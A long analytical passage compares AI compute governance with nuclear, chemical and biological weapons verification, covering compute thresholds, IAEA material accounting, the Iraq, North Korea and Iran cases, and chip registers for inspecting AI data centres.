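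The nuclear line was less obvious than this suggests. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line lay. The NPT leaves enrichment legal, for instance, although the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel. American intelligence analysts observed in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme looked much like a peaceful programme. Physics determines how enriched uranium must be to explode, and instruments can measure that, but governments negotiated how much enrichment capacity a country may have and which buildings it must open to inspectors. By Röhrlich's account, they adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof.

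The lack of a natural line between safe and dangerous AI does not rule out a regime, but governments would still need something measurable to negotiate over. They cannot measure how dangerous a model is the way they measure uranium enrichment, which is one reason so many proposals rely on compute.

### The case against a nuclear framework

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), military technology scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get without them. They argue that AI has no such input and also differs in its range of uses and in the value of possessing it.

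They point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and that the most important application of fission is the bomb. AI is useful in nearly every industry, so restricting it would mean giving up far more. They add that AI is only one of several things that could help a country build weapons of mass destruction. Having more physics PhDs would also help, but nobody regulates physics degrees the way they regulate weapons.

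A rule that covers only the largest training runs would be less burdensome than one that covers all of AI, since most businesses would never notice it. But it would not make the restricted models any easier to separate from their civilian uses. Those models are general-purpose too, and they are probably the ones that businesses most want.

Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI has no excludable input is more contestable. They accept that chips come closest, but cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Sastry and colleagues stress how few companies can make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced production relies on. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market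 for designing data-centre graphics processors. These market shares are several years old. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists this concentration among the main differences between AI and nuclear technology, because uranium sources and processing plants are relatively decentralised.

Chips are therefore excludable, at least for now, and the claim that there is "no equivalent" to uranium is overstated. The objection gets stronger over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given model requires. The IAEA can count nuclear material against a fixed figure, the significant quantity, because physics sets a minimum for a bomb, but a rule about chips has no such minimum to rely on. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls provide time before competitors catch up, and that governments should decide in advance how to use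 it.

They also argue that nuclear weapons have binary value and AI does not. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better model is only slightly more useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, and the best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so roughly four months of progress separated the whole group. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number hides differences between models, but a gap of a few months is very different from the gap between having a bomb and not having one.

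If AI's value is continuous, a regime gains less from keeping any one country below a threshold, and that country loses less by staying below it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value binary, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

One recommendation is to use standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead of a nuclear-style agency. These bodies are good templates where everyone gains by complying, as airlines do when compliance lets them land abroad. They are much less useful against a government or criminal group that wants an AI model because it can cause harm.

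### What Baker and other researchers take from the nuclear case

Baker asks, more narrowly, whether states could verify rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. As in nuclear inspections, the facilities are dual-use, private companies own many of them, and inspectors have to count sensitive equipment without learning too much about it. AI also raises new problems. Enrichment plants release particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, but chips have no obvious equivalent, and AI inspectors might have to check software or the workings of a chip.

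Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed, provided that governments develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets and set up an early, incomplete inspection system that they could quickly expand. This partly answers Horowitz and Kahn by suggesting that inspectors could check large training runs, but the checks depend on technology that still needed development in 2023, and they would not help with models that people have already trained and copied.

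In the 43 works Hatz reviews, researchers compare AI with nuclear technology to study the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between great powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Those interested in domestic rules tend to be optimistic. They look to nuclear power stations, and some want AI developers to show, before proceeding, that certain risks are below an agreed level.

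Historians of the 1940s disagree about secrecy, and their disagreement bears on whether anyone can contain algorithms. Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to stop colleagues from publishing work on fission, and found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. He infers that an AI project with equally tight security would still leak its key ideas, so its developers should not count on a long lead in which to make their system safe. Zaidi and Dafoe think that secrecy can damage both internal deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires.

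Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" express doubt that governments could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency directly, because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies lead the field, and no AI event has united governments as Hiroshima did. Verification is more disputed, and Baker is among those optimistic about it.

Hatz defends the comparison partly by arguing that differences are instructive too, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not rebut Horowitz and Kahn, who object to importing the policies. The review also does not measure expert opinion, because Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, which leaves out people who dismiss the comparison in passing.

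### How many chips does a training run need?

Anyone who wants to control AI through chips has to know how many are enough to matter. The calculation is simple:

chips needed = training FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another. Assume that an H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40 percent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip can do

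10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 32,000 chips, while one of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320, which would be far easier to hide.

By the same formula, a cheat could use fewer chips. The larger run needs only about 7,900 if it lasts a year instead of 90 days, and chips that are twice as fast halve the number. Spreading the work over several sites with slow connections requires more chips because it lowers utilisation. At 20 percent utilisation, the 90-day run needs 64,000 chips.

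### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is a proxy for capability, but the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as developers find more efficient training methods. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer would need only a ninth of the compute after two years, or about 3,600 chips instead of the 32,000. After a little over four years, the requirement would have fallen a hundredfold, to the 320 chips that were once enough only for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

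The real rate is very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026) finds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates differ by an order of magnitude. A 2024 estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The table applies these figures and the threefold assumption to the 32,000-chip run.

| Compute needed halves every | Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after two years |
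|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 800 |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 3,600 |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 4,400 |
| 14.3 months | 1.8-fold | 10,000 |

A regulator planning for 10,000 chips would set up a very different inspection system from one planning for 800.

Algorithmic progress may not even occur at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older neural network design to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If future progress is similar, a threshold could work well for years and then suddenly become much less effective. The gains also depend on scale. An earlier estimate put total progress over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the improvement may have been only 20-fold for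 a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Small developers may therefore benefit less from new methods than the headline rate implies.

AI could also speed up the research that makes AI more efficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of cases even though the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. If that happened, a cap on a country's chips would not limit its capabilities for long. But his model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for training and experiments would hold back progress, and a chip regime would try to create that shortage.

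### Reasoning at run time and copied weights

A threshold on training also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Recent models can "reason" before they answer by writing out long intermediate steps or trying several approaches. This uses more compute per question, and Daley notes that it can add capabilities without a new training run.

Running the imaginary 100-billion-weight model from earlier takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so a million tokens of reasoning on a hard problem use about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is one 500-millionth of a 10²⁶ threshold, and a rule that counts only training would not include it at all. Controls on the chips themselves are less affected, because running many such queries takes a lot of chips.

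Copying is a bigger problem, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can use the model without repeating the training run. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel. A thief who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, but one who steals weights can run them on ordinary AI servers. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by training it a little further. They conclude that governments may be able to control who builds the most advanced models, but will find it nearly impossible to stop those models from spreading once they are released.

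### Why defenders still prefer compute

Defenders of compute controls know about these weaknesses, but argue mostly that the alternatives are worse. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments cannot rely on regulating how people use models, because each copy needs little hardware and could be running almost anywhere. Controlling talent would interfere with freedom of thought and association. Training a frontier model, by contrast, still takes a large data centre, and one estimate they cite found only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Some could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and an inspector who found one would not necessarily know what it was running, but there are far fewer of them than computers that could hold a stolen model.

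Daley points out that a big training run leaves evidence before the model exists, so other governments have a chance to respond before anyone can use or copy it. He regards training compute as a warning sign that is useful for now but will need replacing as the technology changes.

Baker suggests updating the threshold as algorithms improve, but regulators would have to choose whether to lower or raise it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to lower the threshold ninefold after two years to keep restricting the same capability, and the rule would soon cover universities and mid-sized companies. To keep the regime small, they would have to raise the threshold as the leading models grow, as Belfield expects them to, and so permit capabilities they once thought too dangerous to spread. A regime meant to prevent misuse needs the lower threshold, because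 a model is just as useful to a terrorist after it becomes cheaper to train. A regime meant to address the risks of the most advanced systems can use the higher one, and would have far fewer data centres to inspect.

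## How nuclear and chemical inspections work

A compute threshold has to change as algorithms improve, but nuclear inspectors have used the same quantities for decades. Their working rules are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. It is the template for the "comprehensive" safeguards agreements that the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons.

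### From declaration to conclusion

A state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material its safeguards agreement covers within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the layout and capacity of each plant and how material moves through it, and inspectors can visit to check the description. Mines and ore-processing plants are exempt. Full accounting starts once the uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel.

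The next step is to divide the state's nuclear industry into "material balance areas", each small enough for inspectors to track what goes in and out. Plant operators record every change in stock, and the state reports these changes monthly. From time to time, operators also measure everything on hand, and the state reports the result within 30 days.

Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, take samples and make their own measurements. On routine visits they may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They usually give a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and they may make some visits unannounced. The agreement also limits inspections of a reactor to a sixth of a person-year annually. At a plant handling plutonium, the annual limit in person-days is 30 times the square root of the kilograms in stock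 or passing through each year, whichever is greater. For 8,000 kg that is about 2,700 person-days, enough for seven inspectors to be there every day.

Finally, the IAEA tells the state its conclusions, including how much material is unaccounted for in each area and the margin of error. If the agency cannot verify that nothing was diverted, its Board of Governors may report the state to the UN Security Council. The inspectors do not have to prove that the state is building a bomb, or even that any material is missing.

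INFCIRC/153 also has an exception for military uses other than explosives. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor, for example, provided it tells the IAEA and promises not to make weapons from the material. The IAEA keeps track of the total amount of this material but does not inspect it while it is in military use.

### How much material, and how soon

IAEA safeguards aim for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium enriched to at least 20 percent in that isotope. The figures allow for losses during manufacture, but they are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki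 bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

What counts as timely depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The table combines estimates of that time with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
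| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for separated plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For plutonium metal, the detection time goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that had already built and tested the rest of a bomb could finish the metal parts before inspectors were due to notice that any plutonium was missing. Safeguards can still deter such a state, because it would expect to be caught soon afterwards, but they may not give other governments time to stop it.

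### The material balance

Inspectors detect missing material with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inflows − outflows − closing stock

A store that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 30 kg should have 120 kg left. If the operator finds only 119 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for.

At a power reactor the result should be zero, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant is harder to check because it dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium. Some of the plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has some error, so the result is almost never exactly zero, even if the operator is honest.

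Consider a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent in the balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

80 kg / 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so even if nothing has been stolen, the plant's accounts will often show a gap, sometimes one larger than 80 kg. If inspectors calculate one material balance a year, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they should raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kg is unaccounted for. If the operator steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to about 6 percent. It reaches 90 percent, which the IAEA's 2001 glossary treats as a high probability of detection, only if the operator steals about 234 kg,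 or 29 significant quantities.

Balancing the books every month would make a sudden theft easier to detect. About 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, so at the same relative accuracy the error would be under 7 kg. But the operator would have to measure the contents of the whole plant twelve times a year, and could still steal 8 kg in that time by taking two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which is a tenth of the monthly error.

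This is why the agreement also provides for containment and surveillance. Inspectors can seal a container once they have measured its contents, and if the seal is intact on their next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras cover doors and the routes by which plutonium could leave. An operator who hides a theft within the measurement error would still have to get the plutonium out of the building without the cameras recording anything suspicious. Seals also make it harder to use dummy fuel assemblies or to borrow material from another plant during an inspection.

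Seals and cameras can't measure how much material is missing, though, and a broken seal may have an innocent cause. They also work best on containers and doorways, whereas a reprocessing plant has kilometres of pipes. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that governments should forbid large commercial reprocessing plants and large enrichment plants unless there are highly credible assurances that inspectors would catch significant diversions. That seems too strict for a plant in a country that nobody suspects, but the arithmetic supports the worry about plants in other countries.

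### Iraq and North Korea

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Material accounting tests correctness. It can show that a drum contains less plutonium than declared, but it cannot reveal an undeclared drum in another town.

Iraq exploited this before the Gulf War of 1991. It had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors who regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, found it in order. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in buildings it had not declared. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the war and the Security Council gave them far wider powers.

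The main obstacles were limited access and information, not the law. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it, but routine inspectors could visit only agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place and had little information beyond what states supplied. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list several ways a state could get a bomb and note that traditional safeguards aimed to detect only one, the diversion of declared material.

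In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloth and sent the dust to laboratories. One of the isotopes in plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of just over 14 years, so about 5 percent of it decays in the first year and about 13 percent in three years. Separation removes most of the americium, so the amount that has built up since then indicates when the plutonium was separated. The North Korean samples pointed to several separations over about three years, which contradicted the declaration.

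The samples could show that North Korea had lied, but not how much plutonium it had. Inspectors hoped to learn more from two suspected waste sites identified from American satellite photographs. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. Inspectors had detected the lie, but they still depended on North Korea to let them into its plant and on the United States to tell them where else to look.

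### The Additional Protocol

According to the IAEA, these two cases showed that inspectors must also look for undeclared material and activities, and the agency needed more authority for some of the necessary measures. In response, its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state can adopt this legal instrument in addition to its safeguards agreement.

A state with a protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* explains. It must also report on research and on the manufacture of equipment such as enrichment centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit many more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. Routine inspections in Iraq would not have covered a factory making centrifuge parts, but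 the protocol would let inspectors visit one.

With this extra information, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. According to figures from the early 2020s on the website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 72 countries and was still evaluating another 60. For 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force, it could conclude only that their declared material remained in peaceful use.

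The protocol is voluntary. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have long declined to adopt it. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. The states that accept a protocol probably include most of those with nothing to hide, so a good record among them is weak evidence of how well it would work against a state determined to cheat. The broader conclusion also means that the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared work, which would be true even if a state had a well-hidden plant.

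Coverage is even narrower for states with nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion applied only to the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only to selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors have not been asked to assess any of these countries as a whole, and they cannot do so.

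IAEA inspections are still a large operation. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent over 14,000 days in the field the previous year, at more than 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention was written after decades of experience with nuclear safeguards, and its negotiators tried to cover both declared and undeclared sites from the start. Declared sites get routine inspections. Members report the factories that make, process or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the OPCW visit to check whether the declarations are accurate and complete. The convention sorts these chemicals into three schedules. The first contains weapons such as sarin, the second mostly weapon ingredients that have modest commercial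 uses, and the third chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes the visits as "cooperative events".

Routine chemical inspections rely much less on accounting than nuclear inspections do. The chemical industry uses far too much of the third group for anyone to track it by the kilogram, and factories turn many of the chemicals into other products. Inspectors mainly check whether a factory's equipment and records fit its declared business, and whether it is making anything in the first group. Like nuclear accounting, these checks cover the places that a government has chosen to declare.

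Challenge inspections cover everywhere else. Any member can request one at any location in another member's territory, and only the OPCW's Executive Council can block it, by a vote of three-quarters of its members within 12 hours. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. It can also negotiate limits on what they see, known as "managed access", such as covering equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The two periods together can give the government five days, which is long enough to remove a small stock of weapons, though removing every trace is much harder.

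The OPCW completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States in 2001, but no government has ever requested a real one.

This could mean that the procedure works, if the threat of an inspection deters governments from cheating. But governments have also not used it when they suspected violations. During the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, which Iran denied, but never requested an inspection.

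The more likely explanation is that a request is risky for the government that makes it. The accuser has to name a place and give grounds for suspicion, which may expose its spies or satellites. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government moved the weapons the day before, that government can claim that it has been cleared. It can also respond with a request of its own, and many governments have military sites they would rather not show to foreigners. Each year without a challenge inspection makes the next request look like a graver accusation, and so politically riskier still.

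Governments also found other ways to investigate. In April 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto a residential building in the town of Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). Greengarden calls a challenge inspection there "uncharted territory". The OPCW instead sent a fact-finding mission it had created in 2014 for the Syrian war. That was a reasonable way to examine a past attack, but such a mission is not designed to find hidden stocks.

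The two systems also differ in who has to make the accusation. The IAEA can request a special inspection itself, so no single government has to take responsibility for it. But it has rarely done so, and North Korea's refusal showed that the right to request an inspection achieves little when a state is willing to refuse.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has neither kind of inspection. The Soviet Union, one of the three depositaries (governments that keep the treaty's official records), expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it joined. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and ostensibly made vaccines and other medicines.

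Outsiders got a clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders had no right to inspect the site, so the dispute continued for more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

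Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons program. It is hard to tell what a fermenter is for, and biology has no equivalent of a significant quantity, because a few cells can grow into a large stock. When British and American experts toured several Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw equipment that seemed to make little sense for vaccines, but their hosts offered innocent explanations. Still, a right to visit Sverdlovsk soon after the outbreak would have let doctors and investigators test the claim that contaminated meat caused it while the evidence was fresh, and the lie was much easier to maintain without inspections.

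### Iran in late 2026

Iran is currently the hardest test of nuclear safeguards. It has a comprehensive agreement in force, but the IAEA still has no access to the key nuclear sites that Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors that month for their safety. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but the IAEA said in a 13 November report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA's board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

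The main concern is a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA estimated at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of such material within a month, but by the November report it had not checked the stock for 17 months. The agency does not know how much of the stock survived the attacks or where it is.

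Inspectors also need to establish whether a country's declarations are complete. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. Libnanews reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and the IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. But the lost access will be hard to make up for. Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything only if the record is unbroken. After such a long gap, inspectors would have to find the material, measure it and account for whatever was missing, and the bombing may have made an exact accounting impossible.

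The two sides disagree about who should move first. Grossi has suggested gradual technical steps towards letting inspectors back. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access until it condemned the American and Israeli strikes (JNS, *Iran*). INFCIRC/153 contains no such condition. It allows a state to limit access in unusual circumstances, but the state must then promptly make arrangements that let the IAEA do its job.

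## Inspecting AI data centres, and what inspection gives away

No international body has the power to inspect AI data centres, and most proposals for one borrow from the IAEA. Inspectors could account for AI chips much as they do for nuclear material, but they would also have to find out what the chips were running. Unlike bomb-grade uranium, which is worrying wherever it is found, a chip is a threat only if somebody runs a dangerous program on it.

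### Which nuclear tools carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes, and discusses three in detail. An AI version of the agency's database of public information gets the highest rating for feasibility. The IAEA's database collects news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, tags them automatically and passes them to analysts. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, because AI companies already publish "system cards" on their models' abilities and risks but could stop. A compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre gets a low rating, because nobody has the authority to demand it.

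These ratings mostly reflect how much consent each tool needs. The most feasible tools are also the easiest to fool, because a government can keep what it wants to hide out of the news and its voluntary reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable" because it considers only the engineering. Inspectors already know how to count chips, but the rating doesn't cover whether governments, which are under no obligation, would let them in.

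The table summarises the main methods. The last column relies largely on Ansari's April 2026 ratings of 20 mechanisms and on tests published later that year.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who should have each declared chip, and where | Chips that never entered the register | Proposed, needs little new technology |
| On-site count | Declared chips are present | What they are computing | Available |
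| Satellite images and electricity records | A large data centre probably exists | Small sites, or the work inside | Available for large sites |
| Location by signal delay | A chip is within some distance of a known server | Whether someone has stolen the chip's secret key | Close to ready |
| Power-draw monitoring | Whether a chip is training a model | What the model is for | Prototyped on single chips |
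| Workload records | What the operator says each chip did | Whether the records are true | Cloud companies already keep some |
| Re-running samples of training | A declared training run happened as described | What other chips were doing | Proposed |
| Chips that attest to their own use | Which program ran, or how much computing it did | Anything, if the owner can tamper undetected | Commercial versions exist, treaty-grade ones do not |

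### Keeping track of chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a register of AI chips might work. The register would record each chip when it leaves the factory and track its ownership until the chip is verifiably destroyed. Governments would add existing chips through a census based on chip makers' records. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips in person to confirm that the registered owner still had them and had not tampered with them. They would also visit data centres to look for unregistered clusters, and chip factories to make sure every relevant chip entered the register.

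Accounting for the chips in a data centre is in one respect easier than accounting for the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because chips are separate items that inspectors can count.

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip, either. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, *n* random checks will find at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 registered chips and its owner has secretly removed 325, about as many as a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs over 90 days. Then *f* is 0.00325, and to have a 95 percent chance of noticing, inspectors need

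*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00325) ≈ 920 checks

That is less than 1 percent of the chips. If 32,000 were missing, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, eight checks would do.

Security depends on the number of missing chips rather than their share of the register, so a larger register needs more checks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Inspectors would need about 186,000 checks to notice 325 chips missing from a register of that size. If one inspector could check 100 chips a day, that would take 1,860 working days. The IAEA's inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field last year, so checking a global register would be feasible, although travel between scattered sites would add to the cost.

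The formula also applies to tampering at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 percent.

These figures assume that the sample is truly random and that the owner cannot move chips to wherever inspectors are about to look. Checking the chips' locations remotely could help. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says the main weakness is that each chip signs its replies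 with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

### Sites that nobody declared

Random checks can only select chips that are on the register. If a state never registered 10,000 of its chips, all the registered ones can still be accounted for, and random checks have no chance of finding the rest, however many inspectors make. Iraq exploited the same gap in nuclear safeguards before 1991.

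Inspectors would have to find hidden sites some other way, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that AI verification will fail first at this task. Large sites are fairly easy to spot. In the one open study they rely on, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Ten megawatts is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and a site that uses that much needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

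Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills stand out too, so investigators would still have to work out which sites were AI data centres. A 100-kilowatt load does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would use 32,000 chips, would therefore probably be visible, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government that tried to hide a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. The satellite result is based on too few small sites to establish exactly where detection fails.

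Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house just 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, but it has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. But if a register recorded every new chip from the day an agreement began, the hidden stock could not grow and would gradually become obsolete.

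A ban on certain research would be harder still to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

Many of the 28 mechanisms Scher lists therefore depend on people. They include interviews with researchers, international search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher's model for the rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Secret projects have long had reason to fear defectors, as the Soviet biological programme did. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.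 However, AI systems may soon do much of the research, and a secret project would then need fewer people who might talk.

### Working out what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting for checking what the declared chips have been used for. The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can. The operator then tries to show that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden training run.

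Take an imaginary data centre with 40,000 H100s. Over 90 days it has

40,000 × 90 × 24 = 86.4 million chip-hours

If inspectors can verify 95 percent of that, 4.32 million chip-hours remain. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the unverified time could hold

4.32 × 10⁶ × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The operator has shown that it did not carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips, but it could have carried out six runs of 10²⁴. Seventeen data centres with the same record could together have reached 10²⁶ if they could split the work efficiently, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites.

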